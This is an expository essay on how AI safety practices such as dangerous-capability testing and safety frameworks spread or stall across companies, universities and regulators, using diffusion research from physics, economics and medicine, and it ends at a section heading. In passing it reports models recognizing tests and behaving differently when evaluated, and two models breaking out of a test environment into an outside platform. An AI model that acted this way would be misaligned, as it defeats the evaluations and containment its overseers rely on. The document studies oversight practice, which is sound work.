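# How safety practices spread or stall across AI research collaboration networks

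## What a safety practice is and what it means to adopt one

An AI safety practice is a repeatable way of working meant to lower the risk from AI systems. Examples include testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, publishing a policy on severe risks, and staged release, in which access to a new model widens in steps, with safety checks before each one. Companies, universities and governments have taken up such practices unevenly. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a risk policy in 2025, but found few outside checks on whether companies follow these policies. The number of companies that have adopted the practice therefore depends on whether publishing a policy is enough or there must also be evidence that the company follows it.

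### One practice at four depths

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators check whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious harm, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into a computer network. They may give the model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks, or assemble a red team, a group of people who search for weaknesses and change their approach as they learn. Bengio and colleagues write that companies and governments base some highly consequential release decisions partly on the results.

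A company can announce such testing, write it into its procedures, do it routinely, and show that it works. Each of these levels of adoption needs a different kind of evidence.

The evidence of an announcement is a signature, a speech or a press release. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen developers committed to publishing risk policies for their most capable models, and seventeen Chinese companies made pledges through the AI Industry Alliance of China that December. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. A pact that short has little room to specify which tests apply to which models,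 and with what consequences.

The evidence for adoption at this depth is a written procedure that names the test, the models it applies to, the people who run it and what follows from a bad result. The best-known examples are frontier safety frameworks, companies' published policies on how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and respond to what they find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies with one. Signing a commitment does not guarantee such a document. The French company Mistral had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI by December 2025, yet in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies, still recommended that Mistral publish a full safety framework. A procedure can also exist without being public. The White House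 finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, but had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Showing that a company tests routinely requires results for every major model, dated before release, with enough detail about the method for a reader to judge how hard the testers tried. Developers now commonly publish pre-release results in a "system card" that accompanies the model. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on the tests they have carried out, separately from their written frameworks. In July 2026 its seven reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for testing, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Mistral and three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai,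 received an F. Five of the nine companies scored lower on testing than on their written frameworks, and only Google DeepMind scored higher. This is at most a hint that testing lags behind written commitments, because the reviewers weighted the evidence at their own discretion, and two of the five (Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) had no published framework and owed their framework grade largely to Chinese regulation.

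Showing that testing works is much harder. A company that tests every model and reports no danger may have missed it. Bengio and colleagues note that flaws often escape red teams with limited access or resources, and that models increasingly recognize tests and behave differently in them than in real use. Evidence that testing works would include independent evaluators with deep access reaching the same result, cases where a result changed a decision, and signs that testing reduced harm. Some results have changed decisions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Independent checks have begun to appear, with mixed results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, used non-public data to check Anthropic's conclusions about the risks of AI systems that automate AI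 research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Bengio and colleagues report a lack of evidence on whether testing has reduced harm.

The four depths refine an older scheme. In *Implementation Research* (2005), Fixsen, Naoom and colleagues reviewed 743 publications on attempts to put new programs into practice in medicine, social services, business and other fields. They distinguished paper implementation (new policies on file), process implementation (training sessions, forms and a new vocabulary, often with little bearing on the work) and performance implementation (procedures that benefit the people they are meant to serve). They cite an estimate that 80 to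 90 percent of business innovations that depend on people stop at paper implementation. This is a single estimate from another field, and applying it to AI would be a mistake.

Their middle category carries over better, because a company can run many tests without the results affecting its decisions. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed danger threshold to a decision about release. A company without such a procedure could release every model it tests, whatever the results.

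Evaluators also need to establish whether people follow a practice before asking whether it works. Fixsen and colleagues describe a program for former offenders in which only one participant in twenty received the program as designed, so the outcome data were nearly useless for judging the design. *Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008) found strong evidence across about 500 quantitative studies that the level of implementation affects a program's results. Companies also don't always go through the depths of adoption in order. Z.ai had no published framework, but the Future of Life Institute still gave it credit for some incident response and for measures against threats from models in internal use.

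### Practices, findings and norms

Researchers anywhere can learn a finding, such as that models increasingly recognize tests, by reading a paper soon after it is published. A practice, such as running a good test, cannot be learned fully from a paper. According to Bengio and colleagues, the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model may use can all change the outcome. Published guidelines settle some of these choices, but others depend on tacit knowledge, which written instructions do not fully convey. A practice also requires staff and computing power, and it may delay a product.

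A norm is a shared expectation that people ought to do something. When someone doesn't, colleagues object, reviewers ask why, and journalists write about it. A company may follow a practice with no norm behind it, simply because it wants to know what its model can do. Everyone may also agree that something ought to be done while few do it. Norms can weaken too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

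### The parties in late 2026

The leading companies, especially Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can adopt a practice at any depth because they own the models and decide when to release them. They also choose which outsiders may examine an unreleased model and how much those outsiders may publish.

Universities have fewer options. Their researchers can invent tests, try them on models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, and teach the methods to students who later join companies. To test a closed model, they may need special access, which only the company that owns it can grant. A university can make rules for its own staff. Professors who edit journals or run conferences have somewhat more influence because they can set conditions for publication.

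Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio can adopt sound methods and guard their independence, but they cannot compel anyone. Their access is growing, however. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed within weeks, the evaluators could share their broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions.

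AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test AI systems and study their risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISSI staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that has raised doubts about the center's independence. The institutes test unreleased models largely by agreement with the companies, and governments can obstruct this testing. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release. It reversed the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

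Governments can require far more than their institutes can. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days under an export-control directive, according to the Future of Life Institute. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Having these powers does not guarantee that governments will use them. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment, and Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the EU's AI law, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post, 高 reports.

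Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai release the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. They can test models before release as well as other developers can. Staged release suits them less, because nobody can recall a downloaded model or add a check to it later. They can attach a license to a model but have little ability to police how people use it. Chinese regulators can impose conditions on these companies, and the EU can do the same to those that supply the European market.

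### Six people and seven ties

Research on how ideas spread often starts from a map of who works with whom. Each person is a point on the map, and a line between two points, called a tie, stands for a relation the researcher chooses, such as friendship or a shared employer. In a co-authorship network, a tie means that two people have written a paper together. For example, suppose Ada, Bo and Carl work at a company, and Dina, Emil and Fay work at a university. Ada, Bo and Carl have all written papers with one another, and so have Dina, Emil and Fay. Carl and Dina have also written one paper together, which links the two groups.

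That makes seven ties, six of them within a group. Homophily is the tendency to work with similar people. We can measure it by the share of ties within a group, which here is six in seven, or about 86 percent. Six people can form fifteen pairs, six within the groups and nine across them, so if people chose co-authors without regard to employer, we would expect about 40 percent of ties to be within a group.

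Carl and Dina are brokers, people whose ties connect groups that would otherwise have few or no ties between them. Betweenness measures their position by how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. The five people other than Carl form ten pairs. Four of these pairs are colleagues with a direct tie. The other six each join Ada or Bo to someone at the university, and the shortest path for each runs through Carl, so his betweenness is six out of ten, or 0.6. Dina's is the same, and everyone else's is zero. If Carl retires, no path will connect the company and the university.

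A map of joint papers can miss other connections. For example, David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, was a founding research director at the British institute. He also reviews for the Future of Life Institute, on the same panel as Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Even where a connection exists, a practice may not spread through it. Carl may learn from Dina how to run a test but find nobody at his company willing to give him the computing time, or the authority to delay a release.

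### Four views and where they part

Some observers think practices spread through contact between researchers who have similar knowledge, share an employer, know each other, follow the same rules or work near each other. Others think practices spread when gatekeepers, the bodies that control publication, funding or licenses, require them. A third group emphasizes competition and reputation, and expects companies to copy a practice once its absence would embarrass them. A fourth holds that rivalry, secrecy and law keep practices where they began, regardless of the ties between researchers.

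These views can all be right about some cases. They part on five questions:

- Do research ties connect the people who would have to adopt? If closeness does the work, practices should stall where joint papers are few, and the authors of those papers need some say over releases. A gatekeeper's rule can do without either.
- Can tools and outside evaluators carry a practice between groups that barely know each other? If so, closeness matters less than its advocates think, and so perhaps does secrecy.
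- Do scientists' voluntary agreements last without enforcement? Reputation might be enough to hold them together. If only requirements work, they should fade.
- Does adoption on paper change what people do? Gatekeepers and competitors alike see documents more easily than they see daily work, so both could produce a great deal of paper.
- Do practices cross national borders, above all between the United States and China? Rivalry and law should block them there if anywhere, even while findings go on crossing in published papers.

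## The view that practices travel through closeness between researchers

People who think practices spread through closeness base their view on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that no paper fully conveys. If a good dangerous-capability test takes such knowledge, a company that has read about the test still needs to learn it from someone who can already run it, most likely a colleague, former colleague, co-author or friend.

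### Learning to build a laser

The best-known evidence is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a sociological study of how physics laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at higher pressure than earlier ones to produce more power. A Canadian defense laboratory got it working in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

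Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped, four involved someone moving for a long stay. Eleven followed an existing connection, which in one case went back to a physicist being best man at a wedding. The twelfth began with a letter to the laboratory that had the laser. People who had never built the laser could not pass on the skill. Physicists twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but no working laser, and both attempts failed.

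Some authors left details out of their articles deliberately, and others because they didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that the wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long wire slowed the surge of current. Physicists who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor near the electrode. Those who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, and their lasers didn't fire.

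Experts also sometimes insisted on details that made no difference. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A group that tried to follow this advice could not make the electrodes. But another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

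Tests of AI models leave similar room for unwritten know-how. Evaluators have to decide how long to keep trying after a model fails, how to rephrase a request it refuses, and whether a poor score reflects a broken tool or a lack of ability. A team could follow a published method exactly and still get a misleadingly low score because it gave up too early.

The AI team may also have more trouble than the physicists in noticing its mistake. The physicists could see that a TEA laser worked when it made the laboratory wall smoke. Collins told Physics Today that he had no such sign when he turned to gravitational-wave detectors, because the physicists themselves disagreed about whether a detector should be picking up waves at all. A dangerous-capability test is more like the detector. If it finds nothing, either the model is safe or the test is bad. Contact with experienced evaluators may help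 a team tell which, provided those evaluators have not made the same mistake.

Collins conceded that a new experimental technique was probably an unusually favorable case for his argument. Written instructions can also improve. A few years after the laser's announcement, a journal published scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American group that set out to follow the article still began by telephoning its authors. Collins (2001) later studied Russian measurements of sapphire that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. He suggested that adding a little information to experimental reports would help others reproduce results. Researchers may therefore need less personal contact as experts learn which details to write down.

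### Five kinds of closeness

Two groups can be close in ways other than visits and friendships. In *Proximity and Innovation*, Boschma (2005) distinguished five kinds of closeness, or "proximity," that help organizations learn from one another. He argued that too much of any kind leads to lock-in, a loss of openness and flexibility that leaves people unable to see or use new ideas. Boschma, an economic geographer, wrote about firms and innovation, but each kind of closeness has a counterpart in AI safety.

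| Closeness | What the parties share | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Knowledge and expertise | They misunderstand each other. A biologist and a programmer may disagree about what counts as dangerous help without noticing. | They have little new to teach each other. Evaluators with the same training may all overlook the same danger. |
| Organizational | An organization or agreement that coordinates their work | Each can take advantage of the other. A company may advertise an outside test but withhold the access that would make it useful. | Hierarchy and dependence discourage new ideas. Evaluators on a company's staff may avoid tests that could embarrass it. |
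| Social | Trust from friendship, kinship or past work | They hold back know-how. An evaluator may not tell a stranger which of her tests failed. | Loyalty hides bad faith. An evaluator may take an old friend's word that a model is safe. |
| Institutional | Laws, norms and habits | They have no common rules to rely on. Two companies may mean different things by "severe risk." | Rules resist change. Companies may keep running a test that regulators accept after models have outgrown it. |
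| Geographical | A location | They miss informal meetings. A safety team far from any other may hear late about a new method. | The area turns inward. Safety teams in one city may copy one another and ignore better tests elsewhere. |

Boschma treats some cognitive closeness as a prerequisite for learning, because an organization can't use knowledge it doesn't understand. The other four kinds of closeness bring people together, and one can often substitute for another, so he argues that geographical closeness is neither necessary nor sufficient. He cites a study of research projects whose members passed on tacit knowledge over long distances. They had similar expertise, divided tasks clearly under a strong central authority, and occasionally traveled to meet. By contrast, some multinational companies opened plants in a region to gain access to its know-how and failed, because the know-how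 circulated through personal networks they didn't belong to. By the same reasoning, an AI company could open an office beside a leading evaluator and learn little, while a team on another continent could learn a great deal from a former colleague.

For organizations, Boschma recommends loose coupling, with enough connection to coordinate work and enough independence to keep new ideas coming in. METR's employee-like access to Anthropic, combined with its right to publish, has some of these features.

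Cognitive closeness can also discourage rivals from sharing. Boschma argues that competitors in the same field have few complementary skills to share, and that each runs a considerable risk that the other will use what it reveals. The laser builders were guarded too, although most said they could learn from their peers. British university laboratories let visitors in, but often answered questions without volunteering anything. One physicist told Collins he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." The most helpful laboratory was a government defense laboratory, which was so far ahead that it had little to fear from the others. Safety researchers at competing AI companies are very close cognitively, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to share freely.

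Boschma offered a framework and called for studies to test it. He did not say how much closeness is too much, which makes the framework hard to refute. If a practice fails to spread between two groups, someone can always say afterwards that they were too far apart or too close. A fair test would measure closeness and state the expected result beforehand.

Closeness also changes as people work together. Balland, Boschma and Frenken (2015), in *Proximity and Innovation*, described how past ties can increase each of the five kinds of closeness. Partners can learn the same things, bring their organizations closer together, form friendships that outlast the project, develop common rules and settle near one another. A university group that helps a company with one test could later have former students on the company's staff and share a vocabulary with it, which would make the next test easier to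 pass on. Because working together can create closeness, a researcher who finds two groups using the same practice can't assume that the groups were close before they shared it.

The kinds of closeness that matter most can change as a field matures. *Knowledge and Networks* reports that in German biotechnology the effect of geographical closeness on collaboration disappeared over time, while the effect of social ties grew. It also reports that in the video game industry geographical closeness and social ties both mattered throughout, while cognitive closeness mattered only later. AI may have followed either pattern or neither.

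### Who wrote AI papers together, 2001 to 2019

The closest thing to a measurement for AI is now mostly of historical interest. In *Proximity Matters*, Toobaee, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2024) analyzed 45,738 AI publications from 2001 to 2019, by 153,720 authors in 162 countries. They measured how close pairs of authors were over three years and used this to predict whether each pair would publish together in a two-year period. Their worldwide analysis covers about 8.4 million pair observations.

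They measured closeness in the co-authorship network by counting indirect connections. For authors i and j, the score is

Σₖ g(i,k) × g(j,k) / n(k)

Here k stands for each co-author that i and j have in common, g(i,k) is the number of papers i has written with k, g(j,k) is the number j has written with k, and n(k) is the total number of papers by k. In the six-person example, Ada and Dina have never written together, but both have written with Carl. Suppose Ada has written two papers with Carl, Dina one with him, and Carl four in all. Ada and Dina then score 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5. If Carl had written forty papers, they would score only 0.05, since a co-author who works with many people is a weaker connection between any two of them.

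Suppose Bo also writes a paper with Dina. If Ada has one paper with Bo, and Bo has four in all, this second route adds 1 × 1 / 4 = 0.25 and brings the score to 0.75.

Toobaee and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A coefficient of b multiplies the odds by e^b, where e is about 2.718.

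The coefficient for being in different countries was −0.34, so the odds of publishing together were about 29 percent lower than for two authors in the same country (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71). The coefficient for the logarithm of distance was −0.40, so doubling the distance multiplied the odds by about 0.76 (2^−0.40), and increasing it tenfold multiplied them by about 0.40. These distance figures apply to pairs for whom the logarithm of the network score is zero.

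For other pairs, shared co-authors mattered more when the two people lived far apart (the coefficient on the interaction between distance and network closeness was 0.43). At 10 kilometers, a 1 percent rise in the network score was associated with about 5 percent higher odds of a joint paper, compared with about 7 percent at 1,000 kilometers. Toobaee and colleagues conclude that network closeness can partly substitute for geographical closeness. This supports Boschma's claim that people don't need to be near each other if they are close in other ways.

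Most people in the data still worked near their co-authors. Among the Canadian authors, three-quarters of the pairs who published together worked less than 7 kilometers apart.

Cognitive closeness had a large effect too. Toobaee and colleagues used software to sort the vocabulary of titles and abstracts into nine topics, then compared each author's mix of topics. The odds of a joint paper were about 92 percent lower for two authors with uncorrelated mixes than for two with identical mixes. They note that Balland found no significant role for cognitive closeness in 2012. The two results may be compatible, because Balland studied research projects in one industry, satellite navigation, where most partners already had related expertise. Toobaee and colleagues included anyone whose paper mentioned machine learning, whether it concerned medical scans or robots, so expertise varied far more in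 their sample.

The publications that Toobaee and colleagues studied end before any company had a frontier safety framework. The country effect is an average over all pairs of countries, so it cannot show how well researchers in the United States and China work together. More basically, the study measures who published together. This is evidence about who had the chance to learn from whom, but not about who adopted which practices, because two people may publish together without either changing how they work, and a company may take up a practice without publishing anything.

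### Why one contact may not be enough

Closeness may also matter to people who already know how to run a test, because they may be unwilling to take on the burden alone. However, much of the research on networks suggests that things spread best through distant acquaintances. Granovetter (1973) pointed out that close friends tend to know the same people, so a rumor that passes among them keeps returning to people who have heard it. An acquaintance can take it into a new circle. On this view, a broker such as Carl, whose tie to Dina is the only link between the company and the university, would be very valuable.

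Centola and Macy (2007) argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that a single contact can pass on news or disease, but often not behavior that is costly, risky or controversial. People may take up such behavior only after at least two of their contacts have done so. In this process, which they called complex contagion, the number of adopters a person knows matters more than the number of conversations. If each conversation with Dina, an adopter, had a 10 percent chance of persuading Carl, ten conversations would persuade him with a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Under complex contagion, any number of conversations with Dina could fail to persuade him unless he also met another adopter.

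Centola and Macy gave several reasons why people might wait for others before adopting a practice. Some actions have fewer drawbacks or achieve more when others join in, as when rivals also delay their releases for testing. People may doubt that a method works until several colleagues use it, or worry about looking foolish or disloyal if they go first. Emotion can also build up when people gather, though this probably matters more for protests than for model testing.

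Suppose that Dina, Emil and Fay at the university all use a costly new test, and that Ada, Bo and Carl at the company will each adopt it only after two of their contacts have. Dina tells Carl about the test, and he tells Ada and Bo. But Carl knows only one adopter, and Ada and Bo know none, so nobody at the company adopts it.

Now suppose Carl gets to know Emil as well. Carl then knows two adopters and takes up the test. Ada and Bo still hold back because each knows only one adopter, Carl. If Ada then gets to know Dina, she knows two adopters and takes up the test. Bo now knows two as well, Carl and Ada, and does the same. The practice took three ties between the groups to spread, although one was enough for the news.

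The placement of the ties also matters. If the three ties had linked Carl with Dina, Ada with Emil, and Bo with Fay, everyone at the company would know exactly one adopter and nobody would adopt. Centola and Macy call the number of ties between two groups the width of a bridge. In their simplest network, if people adopt a practice only once they know *a* adopters, the bridge must be at least *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties wide for the practice to spread across it. That is one tie when a single adopter is enough, three ties for two adopters and six for three.

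They also simulated networks of 40,000 people in which they replaced local ties with random ones. A few random ties were enough to speed up the spread of news. A moderate number could help a demanding practice spread if people needed to know only a few adopters before taking it up themselves. Too many stopped its spread almost completely, because they broke up the clusters in which people could see several adopters at once.

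Later work weakens the case for staying local. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long-distance ties speed up the spread if people sometimes adopt before they know the usual number of adopters, and it recommends creating such ties rather than introducing friends of friends. A company with one or two enthusiasts willing to go first might need only a single outside contact. *Complex contagions* (2022) adds that wide bridges can also span long distances, as they do among groups of friends on Facebook. For example, several evaluators in London could reassure several engineers in San Francisco.

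The simplest version of Centola and Macy's model also leaves out managers. Everyone in it has the same influence and needs to know the same number of adopters before taking up a practice. In a company, a chief executive who knows one adopter can order a thousand employees to follow a practice, but employees may be unable to delay a release even if a thousand of them support doing so. Centola and Macy also assumed how many adopters people needed to know rather than measuring it, so their simulations show why hearing about a safety practice could be much easier than taking it up, but not how many examples an AI company would need.

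### Influence or similarity

If people who work together turn out to use the same safety practices, there are several possible explanations. Carl may have learned a test from Dina. They may instead have started working together because both already worried about biological weapons, in which case each might have adopted the test without the other. Or a funder may have required both to use it.

Open science is a good source of evidence because anyone can check whether a paper is free to read or its data are public. In *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices*, Haven, Abunijela and colleagues (2023) compared 211 doctoral candidates at four Dutch medical centers with their supervisors. They looked at 2,062 publications and left out any supervisor's paper that the candidate had co-written.

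Candidates were more likely to share data if their supervisors had done so. When software identified the papers with shared data, the odds were 2.2 times as high, adjusted for medical center. The figure rose to 4.6 after people checked the software's results and removed its mistakes. This second estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 11.4), partly because only 34 of the candidates' papers passed the check.

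The result for free-to-read publishing was weaker. When a supervisor published this way more often than the national average, the odds that the candidate would too were twice as high. After Haven and colleagues adjusted for the medical center, the odds ratio fell to 1.64 and was no longer statistically significant. The centers' policies or other characteristics may explain part of the resemblance between supervisors and candidates.

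Even the stronger result on data sharing does not establish that supervisors influenced candidates, and Haven and colleagues say their design doesn't allow causal conclusions. Candidates may choose supervisors who share their outlook. They also usually work in their supervisor's area, and geneticists, for example, may share data more readily than clinical researchers, who have patients' privacy to protect. The selection rules didn't exclude papers that candidates co-authored with their supervisors, so supervisors may have made some of the decisions to share.

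Surveys have a similar problem. In *Open Scholarship Survey*, White reports research by the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes open scholarship. Researchers who thought their field supported a practice used it more often, even after the analysis accounted for their own support. This fits the idea that people follow their colleagues, but people who share data may also mix with others who do, and so overestimate how common sharing is.

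*Beliefs about social dynamics and open science* (Thomas, 2025) found that researchers' views of competition and hierarchy in their field did not predict their attitudes to open science. Most participants had chosen to join a study of open science and already favored it, so their attitudes varied little.

To separate influence from similarity, researchers need situations in which people do not fully choose their contacts. In *Peer Effects in Academic Research*, Bosquet, Combes and co-authors used a French national contest that determines where academics work. They found that colleagues do affect one another, but they did not study data sharing or safety practices. Other economists have measured how much co-authors contribute to one another's productivity by studying collaborations that ended when a scientist died unexpectedly.

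Cheng and Weinberg (2021), in *Marginalized and Overlooked?*, come closer to measuring adoption. They tracked important new ideas through networks of biomedical researchers, using a statistical method meant to remove stable differences that could be mistaken for the effect of a connection. Researchers underused ideas introduced by women, partly because the women had fewer good connections, but the disadvantage remained even at short distances in the network. A close connection may give someone the chance to learn an idea, but prejudice can still keep them from using it. Taking up an idea in a paper is also much easier than changing how a company releases its products.

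Similarity can also make influence stronger. *The Role of Network Structure and Initial Group Norm Distributions in Norm Conflict* (2019) describes an experiment that varied how alike people's contacts were. More people adopted a new health behavior when their contacts resembled them, particularly in tightly knit networks. Because the experimenters controlled the networks, the participants' choice of friends can't explain the result. The experiment is therefore better evidence that closeness causes adoption than any of the open science surveys, although changing a personal habit is very different from delaying a commercial product.

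Lending staff would allow a similar experiment in AI safety. If more companies asked for visiting evaluators than METR or a government institute could send, the lender could pick companies at random and later compare how all the applicants, picked or not, tested their models. It would have to look at release decisions as well as skills, because visitors might teach a company's researchers to run an excellent test, but those researchers might have no say over releases. Co-authorship maps of AI safety can only partly reveal this problem.

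## The view that practices spread when journals, funders and conferences require them

People who favor requirements think that gatekeepers such as journals and funders do more to spread practices than contact between researchers does. If Ada, Bo and Carl all want to publish in a journal that requires a certain test, all three have a reason to run it. None of them needs to know anyone who already uses the test, or to adopt it before the others do.

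### Nosek's five steps

Brian Nosek, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, cofounded the Center for Open Science. Nosek (2018) sets out five steps for changing a research culture: make the new practice possible, then easy, normative, rewarding and finally required. For preregistration, which means recording a study's hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the results, the first step was a public registry. The second was a form that busy people could fill in without changing how they work. Badges on published papers then showed readers that their colleagues preregister. Some journals went on to reward the practice by accepting papers based on the plan, before anyone knew the results. The final step would be a rule requiring preregistration.

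The Center for Open Science's *strategy for culture change* holds that each step depends on the ones before it. It also explains why persuasion is not enough. Most researchers already believe in openness, and many know how to practice it, but they get jobs and grants by publishing often, and journals prefer results that are new, positive and tidy. Teaching these researchers more about openness can make things worse, because they end up wanting to practice it and knowing how, but powerless to do so. Carl is in a similar position, because he can run a test but can't get the computing time.

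Nosek therefore puts requirements last. According to a roadmap for culture change on the website of DORA (2019), a campaign to reform how institutions judge research, the community will "quickly rally behind" new policies once the earlier steps are complete. On this account, a rule succeeds largely because of the work that came before it. The stronger claim, that a rule can spread a practice few people already follow, rests mainly on what happened in medicine in 2005.

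### Trial registration since 2005

Drug companies and researchers had often left unfavorable trials unpublished, which made treatments look better than they were. Registration puts a trial on public record before its results are known, which makes an unfavorable trial harder to hide. A 1997 American law required registration for some drug trials, and the government opened a free registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but university researchers rarely registered their trials.

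In September 2004, after a scandal over undisclosed safety problems with the antidepressant paroxetine, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would consider only registered trials. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling patients from July 2005, and trials already under way had until September 13, 2005 to register. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) compared the registry before and after that deadline. Total registrations rose 73 percent in less than five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. These figures exclude observational studies, in which researchers assign no treatment.

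| Who registered the trial | May 20, 2005 | October 11, 2005 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | 1.1-fold |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | 2.3-fold |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | 17.7-fold |
| All | 11,025 | 19,355 | 1.8-fold |

Registrations grew fastest among universities, whose researchers depend most on publication. Companies also began to register trials that the 1997 law did not cover. Their registrations outside the federal procedure for investigational new drugs rose from 77 to 1,348.

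Over one summer, the number of organizations using the registry rose from 667 to 1,969. By October, 59 percent of the universities, foundations and similar bodies among them were outside the United States. Personal contact seems unlikely to have brought in 1,300 organizations that quickly. The weekly counts also peaked around the deadline, and neither the paroxetine scandal nor a January 2005 disclosure pledge by drug industry associations would explain that timing.

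Part of the surge was a backlog, since the rule also covered trials in progress. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* (Tang, Fukuzawa and colleagues, 2013) counted 112 new academic trials in Japan's largest registry in September 2005, then fewer than 40 a month until the middle of 2008. Registration held up better at ClinicalTrials.gov, which had over 40,000 trials by April 2007 and was adding more than 200 a week, according to the ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration*.

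The Japanese figures also allow a comparison between funder and government rules. In April 2007 the health ministry made registration a condition of applying for its research grants, and Tang and colleagues saw no obvious effect. In April 2009 new government ethics guidelines called for all clinical trials in Japan to be registered. Within a year registrations reached 129 a month, the highest yet, although the guidelines had no legal force. A rule that covers everyone may do more than one that covers a single funder's applicants, even if the funder can enforce its rule more firmly. But growth had begun in mid-2008, when the journal editors widened their rule, so the guidelines can't account for all of the increase.

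Researchers gave the trial registry the information they were required to provide, but were less consistent about optional information. In May 2005, 91 percent of Merck's entries had a phrase such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. By October, under the editors' rule, the figure was below 1 percent. The field for a trial's main outcome was optional, and Pfizer filled it in for 99 percent of its new trials, while Novartis did so for 3 percent. Zarin and colleagues concluded that registering a trial is not in itself a good sign of following the policy. These figures also don't show whether researchers stuck to the outcomes they had registered.

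The rule's effect seems to depend heavily on how firmly a journal applies it. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* examined 302 randomized trials published in leading clinical journals in November 2010. At journals belonging to the editors' committee, 38 of 39 papers (97%) gave a registration number. At other journals that said they followed the committee's recommendations, 95 of 190 (50%) did, only slightly better than the 33 of 73 (45%) at journals that made no such statement. The committee's members are among the most prestigious journals in medicine and probably attract better-run trials, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, endorsing the rule appears to have made little difference at journals that did not check for compliance.

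*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomized trials, calls registration before the first patient enrolls "a minimum best practice" and credits the editors' policy with a substantial increase in registrations. For university researchers, the order was close to the reverse of Nosek's. The registry made the practice possible, but the requirement came before any strong norm, and the norm seems to have developed around the requirement.

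The case is a limited guide to AI safety for two reasons. First, registering a trial means filling in a web form, which takes almost no tacit knowledge. A rule can make people fill in a form far more easily than it can make them good at searching a model for dangerous abilities. Second, the editors acted together. Nosek describes culture change as a coordination problem among many independent bodies that control rewards, and a single journal that turned away unregistered trials would have lost them to its rivals. Closeness may have helped after all, since a dozen editors who already met as a committee could readily agree on a rule that then applied to thousands of researchers they didn't know.

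### Preregistration in psychology

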